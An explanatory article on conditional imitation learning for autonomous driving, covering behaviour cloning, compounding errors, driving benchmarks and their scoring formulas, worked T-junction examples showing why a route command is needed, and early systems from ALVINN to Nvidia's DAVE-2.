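# Conditional imitation learning for autonomous driving, and why perception alone is not enough to control a vehicle

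## How does a car learn to drive by imitation?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a skill from records of someone who already has it. In autonomous driving, the records come from a human driver or sometimes from another program. Cameras film the road while a computer logs how the driver steers, accelerates and brakes. Training then fits a neural network to these records so that it responds to similar images with similar actions. The approach is popular partly because demonstrations are easy to collect, since anyone who drives a suitably equipped car produces them.

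*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys driving networks, from early ones that turned camera pixels into steering to vision-language-action models, which build a driving system on top of a language model. According to the survey, nearly all of them first learn to drive by imitating recorded drivers, whatever training follows.

### Behaviour cloning

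An *observation* is the car's sensor data at one moment, usually one or more camera images and the car's speed. An *action* is the response, either a steering angle and an acceleration or, in most recent systems, a short planned path that a separate controller follows. The *expert* is the driver recorded in the log. The *policy* is the function that turns observations into actions, here a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters.

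The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which treats driving as an ordinary prediction problem. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write its objective as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the i-th observation in the log, aᵢ is the expert's action at that moment, F is the policy, and θ is its parameters. The loss grows as the policy's output moves further from the expert's action. Codevilla and colleagues use the squared difference in steering plus a weighted squared difference in acceleration. Their steering scale runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), so if the expert steered at −0.3 and the policy outputs −0.2, the steering part of the loss is 0.01. If the policy outputs −0.1, it is 0.04. Training runs the policy on batches of logged moments and repeatedly adjusts θ by a small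 amount in the direction that lowers the total loss.

That objective includes no terms for lanes, collisions or destinations. Training on it produces good driving only if the expert drives well and the observation contains the information the expert acted on. The image contains that information for keeping to a lane, but not for choosing a turn at a junction, because that choice also depends on where the driver is going.

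### Modular and end-to-end driving

A car is driving along a residential street that ends at a T-junction. A garden wall stands straight ahead, the cross street is open in both directions, and the passenger's destination is to the left. The car's software has to convert the instruction "turn left here" into a movement of the front wheels.

A *modular stack* divides driving among separate programs. In the classic division, described in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), a route planner chooses the way to the destination, a behaviour planner decides on manoeuvres such as changing lane or crossing an intersection, a motion planner computes the exact path around obstacles, and a controller converts that path into throttle, brake and steering. At our T-junction, the route planner supplies "left" and the behaviour planner decides when to stop and go. In an example from *Vehicular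 Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022), the behaviour planner makes the car stop at the line, watch the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and go when its turn comes.

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a small stack of this kind. Their route planner runs a standard search algorithm over the street network and outputs only "left", "right" or "straight" at each intersection, without any geometry. Each instruction is a value in a program, so a person can trace it through the system and check which line of code acts on it. One vision network labels every pixel as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or something else, and another network estimates whether an intersection is near. The local planner is a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a few modes: following the road, turning left, turning right, crossing an intersection, or stopping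 for a hazard. When the vision system detects an intersection and the route instruction is "left", the planner switches to its left-turn mode and generates a series of nearby points, and a feedback controller steers the car towards them.

*End-to-end driving* replaces the perception and planning modules with one network that maps sensor data to an action or a path. Its supporters hope to train perception and planning jointly for the final task, and to avoid losing information at hand-designed interfaces. But behaviour cloning as written above has no input for the route instruction, since F takes only oᵢ, so the designer has to add one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did so in the imitation-trained network that they compared with their modular stack. The same route planner gave both systems the same kind of advice, which the network received as a command alongside the camera image. A practical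 end-to-end car therefore still has a route planner, but no programmer writes the rule that connects "left" to the steering. The network makes that connection only if it learned to do so in training.

### Distribution shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples a network meets in use resemble those it trained on. Driving breaks this assumption because the policy's own actions determine what the camera films next. Suppose the car approaching the T-junction steers slightly too far to the right. A moment later it is closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove, and the picture matches nothing in the log. The next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes the car even further off course. This mismatch between training views and driving views is called *distribution shift*, and it usually makes errors compound.

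Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case for how mistakes accumulate when each one can change what the policy sees next. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at any one step while it sees the kind of view the expert recorded, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. If mistakes did not affect later views, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In the worst case it is T²ε, roughly because a first mistake can come at any of T steps, with probability ε each time, and can spoil up to T remaining steps. A policy that makes ten decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute. With one error in 10,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes in that minute is 0.06 if they do not affect later views and 36 in the worst case.

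Some constructed problems reach that bound, but mistakes on the road are often easier to correct. If a competent driver could bring the car back within a few steps, one wrong action does little damage, and the expected damage again grows only in proportion to T. This holds only when the policy's error rate is low on the views that its own driving produces, and a log of good driving contains few of those views because good drivers seldom drift. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the policy drives, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation that results, and the policy is retrained on all the data gathered so far. Codevilla and colleagues addressed the same problem by deliberately recording recoveries from drift.

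Larger networks have not solved the problem. Yang and colleagues still give the example of a small lane-centring error that builds up until the car leaves the road. They add that a pointwise loss gives the same score to two paths equally far from the expert's, even if one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking. Developers now commonly add a later training stage in which the policy learns from rewards, comparisons between better and worse paths, or a stronger teacher.

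### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Compounding errors also complicate testing. In *open-loop evaluation*, testers replay recorded driving and compare the policy's output with what the expert did, typically by measuring the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one (the displacement error). The policy's output never moves the car, so the test can't show how errors compound. If the policy plans a path into the garden wall, the test records an error of some metres, but the next image still comes from the recorded drive, in which the car is turning left correctly.

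In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy drives, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, consider this the more faithful measure but note that safety limits it to simulation. Testing a single policy can take hours, and scores vary from run to run.

Open-loop tests are easier to run than closed-loop tests, but displacement error is not a reliable substitute for a closed-loop score. Dauner and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, point out that about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a dataset that researchers long used for open-loop tests, involve trivial straight driving. A network that received only the car's own motion, and no images, matched the best displacement errors on nuScenes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared displacement error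 with closed-loop scores for seven policies and found a rank correlation of −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample. UniAD had the smallest displacement error of the seven but the second-worst closed-loop score.

### CARLA, Bench2Drive and NAVSIM

Most experiments on this subject use one of three settings. One is CARLA, a free simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017. It renders towns with buildings, traffic, pedestrians and changing weather, and it responds to the policy's actions at every step. The first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. A typical task was to reach a given destination within a time limit. Because the images are computer graphics, a policy that succeeds in CARLA may not work with real cameras.

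Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, each containing one awkward situation from among 44 types. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues describe it as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Its main measure, the *driving score*, is the percentage of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over routes. Wang and colleagues list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle scores 60 for that route, or 42 if it also runs a red light. The *success rate*, a stricter measure, is the share of routes that the car completed without an infraction. Among the fifteen policies whose results Wang and colleagues collected, driving scores range from 42 to 89 and success rates from 15% to 71%.

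The test protocol can change these scores. One policy, Hydra-NeXt, scores 73.86 under Bench2Drive's usual rules and 65.89 under an older CARLA protocol that counts slow driving as an infraction. Bench2Drive also reports a comfort score, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that across eight policies it had a 0.97 correlation with the time the car spent standing still.

NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. It uses about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples from real recordings. The policy receives camera images, optionally laser-scanner data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command (left, straight or right). It outputs a single plan for the next four seconds, which it cannot revise. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements, so other vehicles don't brake for the car. Dauner and colleagues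 removed most of the easy scenes, so holding speed and heading constant scores about 21 out of 100 on the test set, compared with 95 for the human drivers. The best policies in Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison score 92 to 93.5.

The points come from the *PDM score*, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

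- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable surface and otherwise 1.
- TTC (time to collision) drops from 1 to 0 if at any moment the car, continuing at its current speed and heading, would hit something within a set time.
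- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car gains along the centre line of the route, as a fraction of what the rule-based planner could safely have gained.
- C (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.

Since NC and DAC multiply everything else, a serious collision or an excursion off the road wipes out the whole score for that scene.

The PDM score predicts closed-loop driving far better than displacement error does. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 between PDM scores and Bench2Drive driving scores, though they compared only eight policies and took the figures from published papers. The clearest exception, SafeDrive, ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. They attribute this to excessive caution and the penalties for slow driving. Their explanation may be right but looks incomplete, because Bench2Drive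 reports slow driving separately under the rules used for these scores.

A more basic gap in the formula is that none of its five parts directly checks whether the car took the commanded route. Ego progress comes closest, but Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, note that it measures nearness to the route's centre line and gives partial credit to paths that end somewhere else. The extended score in NAVSIM's second version adds parts for obeying traffic lights, keeping to the lane and not driving against traffic, but none for following the command.

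Suppose the command at the T-junction is "left" and the policy plans a smooth right turn that endangers nobody. NC, DAC, TTC and C all equal 1, so the plan scores 7/12, or about 0.58, even with no credit for progress, and more with partial credit. A plan that turns left but clips the kerb scores 0.

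## Why can a camera image not settle what the car should do?

A driver going left and a driver going right at a T-junction see the same scene but turn the wheel in opposite directions. Codevilla and colleagues built conditional imitation learning on this fact.

### Adding the driver's intention to the equation

Behaviour cloning implicitly assumes that the observation alone explains what the expert does. In other words, the expert's action a is a function of the observation o, written a = E(o). A function has exactly one output for each input, so the same observation must always lead to the same action. This is nearly true for lane keeping, and Codevilla and colleagues think that is why imitation learning worked early on for such tasks.

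At a junction the assumption fails. The log may pair almost the same image with a left turn on Monday and a right turn on Tuesday, and no function of the image can return both. Codevilla and colleagues therefore add a second input, h, for the expert's internal state, which can include intentions, goals and prior knowledge:

a = E(o, h)

Given both the picture and the destination, there is again one action. But the policy still receives only the picture. Putting the new expression into the behaviour-cloning objective makes the mismatch visible:

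minimise over θ: Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ; θ), E(oᵢ, hᵢ))

The action that F has to reproduce depends on hᵢ, which F never receives.

Nobody can record everything in a driver's head. Training needs only a useful part of it, and drivers already report one such part whenever they switch on the indicator. Codevilla and colleagues write this part as a command c = c(h), store it with each logged moment and give it to the policy:

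minimise over θ: Σᵢ loss(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

During training, the command accounts for the different actions the expert takes when camera images are similar. Once the car drives itself, a passenger or a route planner supplies the command instead of the expert.

### The T-junction in numbers

Suppose a left turn means steering at −0.5 and a right turn means +0.5, and half the recorded drivers went each way. A policy that sees only the image must choose one number, x, for both groups. Its expected squared error is

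0.5 × (x + 0.5)² + 0.5 × (x − 0.5)²

which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 0.25. Training therefore favours holding the wheel straight and driving at the garden wall, which no driver in the log ever did.

If 70% of the drivers turned right, the output that minimizes the expected squared error moves to 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.2, with an expected loss of 0.21. A proper right turn at +0.5 would have an expected loss of 0.30, because it is wrong by 1.0 in 30% of cases. Minimizing squared error therefore produces a slight right turn that misses the road instead of a proper one that matches most of the drivers.

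That preference comes from squaring the error. Absolute error, the plain distance between output and action, has its minimum at the median of the recorded actions. With 70% right turns, the median is +0.5, so a policy trained on absolute error makes the same right turn as the majority. With an even split, every output from −0.5 to +0.5 has the same expected absolute error, so the loss does not favor any of them.

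| Drivers turning right | Loss | Policy receives | Best output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | squared | image | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | squared | image | +0.2 | 0.21 |
| 70% | absolute | image | +0.5 | 0.30 |
| any share | either | image and command | −0.5 or +0.5, as commanded | 0 |

The general result needs two pieces of notation. E[a | o] is the average action among all the moments that look like o, and Var(a | o) is the variance of those actions, their average squared distance from that mean. For any output x, the expected squared error at o is

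Var(a | o) + (x − E[a | o])²

The policy's output x affects only the second term, which is zero when x = E[a | o]. The first term, Var(a | o), remains no matter how large the network is or how long it trains. Averaged over all observations, the lowest achievable loss is therefore the mean of Var(a | o). If the policy also receives the command c, the lowest achievable loss falls to the mean of Var(a | o, c), which is the variance among drivers who saw the same thing and were making the same turn.

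Real drivers' steering varies around ±0.5. If each group's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1, the within-group variance is 0.01. In the 70–30 case, the lowest possible loss is then 0.22 without the command and 0.01 with it. The command removes only the variance that comes from the choice of turn.

This explains why a command helps, but it mixes three claims that need separate evidence: driving logs are ambiguous, a network with a single output handles that ambiguity badly, and a passenger needs a way to direct the car.

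### How often the image leaves the choice open

In *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) recorded this ambiguity on real roads. Their system picked a legal manoeuvre at random for each intersection and announced it to the driver only after the car had cleared the previous intersection. They logged 321 encounters at 117 intersections. The driver could legally go left, right or straight in 145 encounters, and had two of these options in the other 176. Because the choice was random, footage from before the announcement could not predict it better than guessing among the legal options.

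Most driving is not like this. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets*, trained networks on about 22,000 dashboard-camera clips to predict whether the driver would go straight, stop, turn left or turn right in the next third of a second. A network that received only the car's speed was right 80.1% of the time, and the best network with images reached 84.6%. Xu and colleagues point out that the model cannot be perfectly accurate because it cannot know the driver's intention, though surely that does not explain all of the remaining errors. *MARS Policy* (2026) similarly observes that, in robot learning more broadly, tasks need several possible actions at a few decision points and hardly anywhere else.

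Even at a junction, the ambiguity is brief. The options narrow as the driver moves into a turning lane, slows down and begins to turn the wheel. When a car in Xu and colleagues' videos was starting a left turn, their model gave most of the probability to continuing left and a little to going straight. Near the end of the turn, only continuing left remained. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tried a baseline that used neither camera nor language and assumed the car would keep its current speed and rate of turning. On separate drives guided by a passenger, it correctly identified 60% of left turns and 54% of right turns up to three seconds ahead. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model, identified about 90%, though its average path error was almost the same with or without the passenger's instruction.

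So Var(a | o) is small on an open road, rises for a few seconds before a junction and drops again once the turn is under way. Averaging over a whole log makes the problem easy to miss. If one frame in twenty resembled the 70–30 T-junction and the rest were fully predictable, the lowest possible average loss would be about 0.01, the same as a steering error of 0.1 in every frame. A developer would not suspect from that figure that the policy lacked the information to choose which way to turn.

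In a log, the frames recorded after the expert begins a turn reveal the expert's intention. When the policy drives, it has to begin the turn itself, before any frames can provide that clue.

### What single-output networks do at junctions

Policies trained without commands mostly don't drive at the wall, although the averaging example predicts that they will. Codevilla and colleagues trained one with squared error and tested it in CARLA. It didn't know its destination, and reached it in only 20% of drives in the training town, compared with 88% for their best commanded policy. But it covered 5.76 km between infractions, compared with 2.34 km for the commanded policy. They explain that it usually took the simpler route at each intersection. It would have been very unlikely to drive that far between infractions if it had steered for the average of left and right at every intersection.

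Later experiments in CARLA gave similar results. Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025), in *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, gave their policies a top-down drawing of the road with no route marked on it. Their behaviour-cloning policy, which output a single-peaked distribution, mostly circled one or two blocks without crashing. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, trained a squared-error policy on 34 routes that took different turns at the same intersections. From a fixed start, it drove the same path every time. They note that the mean of the recorded options minimises the loss, but a finite network may settle on one of those options instead.

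*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on robot manipulation rather than driving. A network trained by regression does, as expected, output an action between two demonstrated ones when both occur at the same observation. But a camera image has so many dimensions that a finite set of demonstrations rarely contains two nearly identical observations with conflicting actions. The network can then fit both actions by switching sharply between them as small details of the observation change.

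At our T-junction, Monday's image has a long shadow across the road and Tuesday's has a parked van. A large network can learn to turn left when the shadow is present and right when the van is. The images in that log do determine the actions, but through details unrelated to where the driver was going. On a new day, the car may make a good turn but choose its direction based on the light.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether policies designed to represent several actions did so in practice. They drew 64 actions from such a policy at each step and executed the average. If the samples had fallen into separate groups, as left and right turns do, averaging them should have ruined performance. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on one task, from 99% to 97% on another and from 80% to 76% on the hardest.

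Networks do average conflicting examples when those examples are dense enough. Machado and Antonelo used a toy problem with 20,000 small images, each containing one or more shapes, where any point inside any shape counted as a correct answer. A network trained with squared error missed the nearest shape by 4.02 units on average, compared with 0.68 for a network that could represent several answers.

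The averaging result is therefore mathematically correct, but it does not reliably predict what a particular trained network will do. It should matter more as driving logs grow, because a fleet that passes the same junction thousands of times will record many near-identical views followed by opposite turns. A policy that chooses a turn based on shadows is safer than one that drives at the wall, but it can still take the passenger to the wrong place.

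### Policies that keep several options open

If the trouble is that one number has to stand for two turns, an obvious reply is to let the policy output more than one number. Codevilla and colleagues anticipated this and mention that a designer could treat the expert's choice as random. There are several ways to do it:

- A *mixture* policy outputs a few bell curves over the steering angle, each with a weight. At the 70–30 junction it would put weight 0.7 near +0.5 and 0.3 near −0.5.
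- A *diffusion* policy starts from random noise and refines it in steps into an action, so different starting noise can end in different turns.
- An *energy-based* policy scores candidate actions and chooses among those with the best scores.

All three can represent "left or right, but nothing in between", and experiments confirm that this works. Xu and colleagues' network divided the possible directions into small bins and gave almost no probability to the directions between the two ways through an intersection. Antonelo and colleagues gave their energy-based policy no commands in training or in driving. It sometimes turned left and sometimes right at the same T-intersection, and it covered the whole town over a long drive.

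Passengers also have no way to tell a policy that sees only camera images where to go. Suppose they want to go right 70% of the time, and the policy samples its turns in the same proportion without knowing what the current passenger wants. It takes the desired turn with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always choosing the likelier turn raises this to 0.70. Over ten such junctions, the chance of following the whole intended route is about 0.4% with sampling and 2.8% with the likelier turn. Codevilla and colleagues say that such a car would "wander the streets". Antonelo and colleagues in effect agree, since they leave the use of commands to reach a destination to future work.

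*Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization* (Amini, Rosman and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with two kinds of steering output. From camera images and a road map, the network produced a probability distribution over steering values, made of up to three bell curves. It used one curve on ordinary stretches of road and several at forks and intersections. When the network also received a map with the route highlighted, a separate output gave a single steering value that followed the route. The network could identify the possible turns from the images and the plain map, but it needed the route to choose among them.

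An imitator can also behave inefficiently when it lacks something the expert knew. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a counterpart of the averaging result for policies that output probabilities. The best imitation reproduces the expert's choices, averaged over whatever the imitator cannot see. In their example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and only the expert knows which end. A perfect imitator steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end wall. If the goal is ten squares away and the agent sees one square ahead, it takes 91 steps on average, by a standard random-walk calculation. An agent that picked a direction, kept to it and turned back if it was wrong would average 19.

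A driving policy that samples a new action ten times a second could switch back and forth between routes at the junction in the same way, at least until the car's heading makes one route more likely. Policies that commit to a plan several seconds long should do this less.

The policy could propose several paths, and a separate program that knows the route could pick one that follows it. This works in principle, so the command doesn't have to be an input to the network. But the car still needs the route as a navigation signal, which is now applied to the network's output. The method also works only if the right path is among the proposals. If only 1% of drivers at a junction turned left, ten independent samples would include a left turn less than 10% of the time.

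Multiple outputs are still useful when the model is given a command. Machado and Antonelo point out that commands need labels, and that labelling the route doesn't resolve other, unlabelled choices. A driver told to turn left can still pass a stopped delivery van on either side, and averaging those two paths is as bad as averaging two turns.

### What a command leaves out

The policy needs the camera image as well as the command, because "left" doesn't specify where the kerb is or whether a cyclist is crossing. Suppose the command is active for the whole approach to the junction, and the expert steers at −0.5 in a fifth of those frames and at 0 in the rest. A policy that received the command but no image would minimize squared error by steering at −0.1 the whole way, and the car would drift off the road. The image can also provide far more information than the command, since a choice among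 four commands carries at most two bits.

A command also covers only a small part of h. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (Wang, Ścibior and Wood, 2019) splits what the image does not determine into the command and a list of 64 numbers for the rest of the driver's "mental state". The numbers have no assigned meaning and account for whatever else makes two drivers act differently in the same place with the same command.

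Much of that remainder is harmless. If one driver brakes early and another late, a policy that brakes somewhere in between is fine. The size of the leftover variance is a poor guide to danger, because the danger depends on whether the average of the recorded actions is itself an acceptable action. The average is usually acceptable for braking style, but not when some drivers pass the van on the left and others on the right.

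Some of h is hidden only because the policy sees so little. Codevilla and colleagues' network received only the current image, so it had no access to a speed-limit sign that the driver had passed ten seconds earlier and could still remember. A policy with a longer record of past images could use the sign. Other hidden facts, such as how slippery the road is, become apparent gradually. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) analyses hidden information of this general kind and finds that, under suitable conditions, a learner that practises in the environment can approach the expert's average performance over time, while methods that learn only from a fixed log tend to produce policies that repeat their previous actions. However, neither more cameras nor more driving will reveal the passenger's destination.

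The expert can also know things that the policy could never get from its sensors. This is a serious problem in simulation, where the expert is often a program with access to the simulator's complete state. *IGDrivSim* (2024) illustrates this with a maze. An expert that sees the whole maze never needs to explore, so a learner with a limited view never sees exploration in the demonstrations and does not learn it. Similarly, on the road, an expert that knows the street behind a hedge is empty has no reason to creep forward and look. A policy that copies it learns to pull out without looking first, and the command "left" does not correct this.

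*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in CARLA. The standard expert program reacted to pedestrians and vehicles that the learner's cameras could not see, and it knew the exact speed of every vehicle, so it could pass through gaps with very little margin. Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert so that it ignored road users outside the camera view, braked for visible hazards nearby even when it predicted no collision, and drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain. They then used this expert to record a dataset of the same size and trained the same network on it.

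On a benchmark of 36 routes, each about 2 km long, the learner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better than before. On the much shorter routes of Bench2Drive, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. In the notation above, a command lowers the unexplained variance by giving the policy part of h. Nguyen and colleagues instead lowered it by preventing the expert from acting on parts of h that no policy could receive.

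## What did earlier end-to-end systems get wrong?

Engineers knew long before 2017 that end-to-end systems had trouble at junctions. Dean Pomerleau, who built one of the first neural networks to steer a vehicle, described the problem in 1988 and had a partial remedy within a few years. Two influential later systems avoided it because their builders chose tasks in which the network never had to pick a road.

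### ALVINN at a fork

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, describes a network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network's main input was a 30-by-32-pixel camera image. It also received a coarse image from a laser range finder and one number indicating whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings a moment earlier. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing a different steering curve from sharp left to sharp right.

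This first version learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, drawn by a program Pomerleau wrote, rather than from a human driver. The correct answer for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The training target was 1.00 for the unit representing that curve, 0.89 for its two neighbours, and then 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 further out. When the network drove, the van followed the curve of the most active unit. After half an hour of training, the network could drive the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. A conventional vision system at the same university drove the path about as accurately and twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop and tune.

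Pomerleau reported that at a fork the network could produce two very different directions, one for each branch, and that the steering often swung between them. This happens because the van follows only the output unit with the highest value, and its previous choice is not carried forward. Suppose the unit for the left branch is at 0.80 and the unit for the right branch is at 0.78, so the van steers left. If the values in the next image are 0.79 and 0.81, it steers right. A tiny change in the view has reversed the steering, and without intervention the van would eventually leave the road.

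Codevilla and colleagues quote Pomerleau's remark to support their argument that the image does not determine the action. It does support that argument, but the cause was probably different from the one in the T-junction example, where drivers took opposite turns from the same view. Pomerleau's program computed a single answer for every scene, and his description mentions no forks among the scenes. He found that many hidden units responded to a road in any of up to three positions and activated the matching steering directions. A picture containing two roads would therefore produce two hills of activation, even though no training example had shown a choice.

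*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) also described this problem, 25 years before conditional imitation learning. If the network had only one steering output, conflicting signals to turn left and right would send the van straight ahead. A row of output units can at least represent the two options separately.

### Learning from a driver

By 1991, ALVINN learned to steer from a person's driving. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a smaller network, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, that trained while someone drove the van at about four miles an hour. Five minutes of driving provided enough training data, except that it included no examples of recovering from drift.

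Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software. It shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering to suit each new position, which turned one image into fifteen. The software also kept 200 recent scenes so that the network would not forget how to take curves during a long straight stretch. Each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten scenes on which the network made the smallest errors, plus five chosen at random. This method preceded DAgger by nearly twenty years and required no extra labelling from the expert.

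The networks drove for up to half a mile on each type of road, until they reached its end or a difficult intersection. ALVINN later covered 21.2 miles of highway in open traffic at an average of 45 miles an hour. Pomerleau had put it in the left lane to keep it away from exit ramps, which are forks to a system that follows the road. The run ended when the network could not handle a change in the road's width.

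### Adding a route to ALVINN

Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe connected the driving networks to a map in *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance* (1991). They explain in their chapter in *Annual Report 1991* that the networks needed a map because they oscillated at junctions, and because even a network that chose one branch without oscillating could not determine which branch led to the destination. Codevilla and colleagues made the same two points in 2017.

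The map contained the geometry of the roads and the positions of landmarks such as mailboxes. Before a trip, a person drew trigger lines across the roads on the map, and the system sent a message whenever the van crossed one. Between junctions, the neural network for the current type of road steered the van. At a junction, a rule-based program called the arbitrator switched to a steering direction computed from the map, so the road-following network did not steer the turn. This way, the van drove half a mile from one house to another, through three intersections and around parked cars, and stopped a metre from its destination.

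This approach was weak because it needed the van's exact position. The van's inertial navigation system, which estimates position from the vehicle's own motion, drifted by about 1% of the distance travelled. After half a mile, the estimate could be off by about eight metres, easily enough to start a turn in the wrong place, so the system had to keep correcting it against the mapped landmarks.

A second arrangement needed much less precision because it used the two hills. The arbitrator compared the network's output with the nearest ideal single hill. The match was close on an ordinary stretch of road but suddenly became poor at a fork, which indicated that the van had reached the intersection. The map module then supplied a coarse instruction, such as "turn right at this intersection", and the arbitrator steered by the right-hand hill. According to Pomerleau, the van completed a 400-metre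 course with three intersections this way.

That instruction was effectively a command, but the arbitrator applied it to the finished output, and it was not part of the network's training. It could therefore select only among the roads that the network had already detected. If a side street left at a right angle and lay outside the camera's view, the output had no hill for it, and the arbitrator could not select it when told to turn right. *Vision-Based Neural Network Road and Intersection Detection and Traversal* (Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe, 1995) extended ALVINN to detect roads and drive through simple intersections. It used a geometric model to create images of selected parts of the scene, and monitored how ALVINN responded to each.

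### Obstacles without a destination

In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005), LeCun, Muller and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type suited to finding patterns anywhere in an image, to steer a 50-centimetre model truck called DAVE. The project page at New York University describes DAVE as a proof of concept for a US government programme on learning robots. The network received one pair of images from two forward-facing cameras and had two outputs, "turn left" and "turn right".

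The system built by LeCun and colleagues needed no route because of how they collected the data. A person drove the truck by remote control, going straight except to steer around nearby obstacles, and started each turn at roughly the same distance from the obstacle. The driver had no destination in mind, so the images explained nearly everything the driver did.

The driver could still often pass an obstacle on either side. The network's output fell into a different category from the driver's (left, straight or right) on 35.8% of the test images. LeCun and colleagues attribute some of these mismatches to cases where both sides were valid, and some to small differences in when a turn began. They judged from a plot of 8,000 test frames that the truck would have avoided nearly all obstacles. This open-loop judgement looks optimistic. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del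 Testa and colleagues, 2016), co-written by two people who had worked on the truck, put the truck's average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex surroundings.

### Nvidia's lane follower

Bojarski and colleagues built a full-size successor, DAVE-2, at the chip company Nvidia. Its network had nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. One layer normalised the image, five convolutional layers extracted features, and three more turned these into a steering value of 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. Driving straight gives 0, and a left turn with a 20-metre radius gives −0.05.

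DAVE-2 had the single steering output that Pomerleau had argued against, and it was trained on squared error. This did little harm because the training data excluded turns and lane changes. By March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving and labelled it by what the driver was doing, and they kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane.

Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras behind the windscreen to teach the system to recover from drift. The left camera filmed roughly what the central one would see if the car had drifted left, and the right camera did the same for drift to the right. Software created the views in between, as well as views from a rotated car. The team paired each image with a steering value that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. To shift a view, the software assumed that everything below the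 horizon was flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees, but the team found that the distortion caused little trouble in training.

### What 98% autonomy leaves out

Before driving on roads, Bojarski and colleagues tested the network in a simulator that replayed about 100 miles of recorded driving and warped each image to match where the network would have steered the car. When the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds:

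autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time in seconds) × 100%

"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" counts each intervention in simulation as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy. For its road tests, the paper reports the share of time in which the car steered itself. This was about 98% on a typical drive between two towns in New Jersey, and the car also covered ten miles of a divided highway without an intervention. If each intervention again counts as six seconds, 98% means one intervention every five minutes.

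The road figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, which the human driver made. Suppose a half-hour drive includes ten turns of ten seconds each, and the network steers for 98% of the other 1,700 seconds. The network then steers for 92.6% of the whole trip, but the car would not reach its destination without the human, who makes all ten turns. Any measure based on time understates the importance of turns because they are short.

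The simulator's test also cannot detect when a car runs a red light or hits the vehicle ahead, because it checks only the car's distance from the lane centre.

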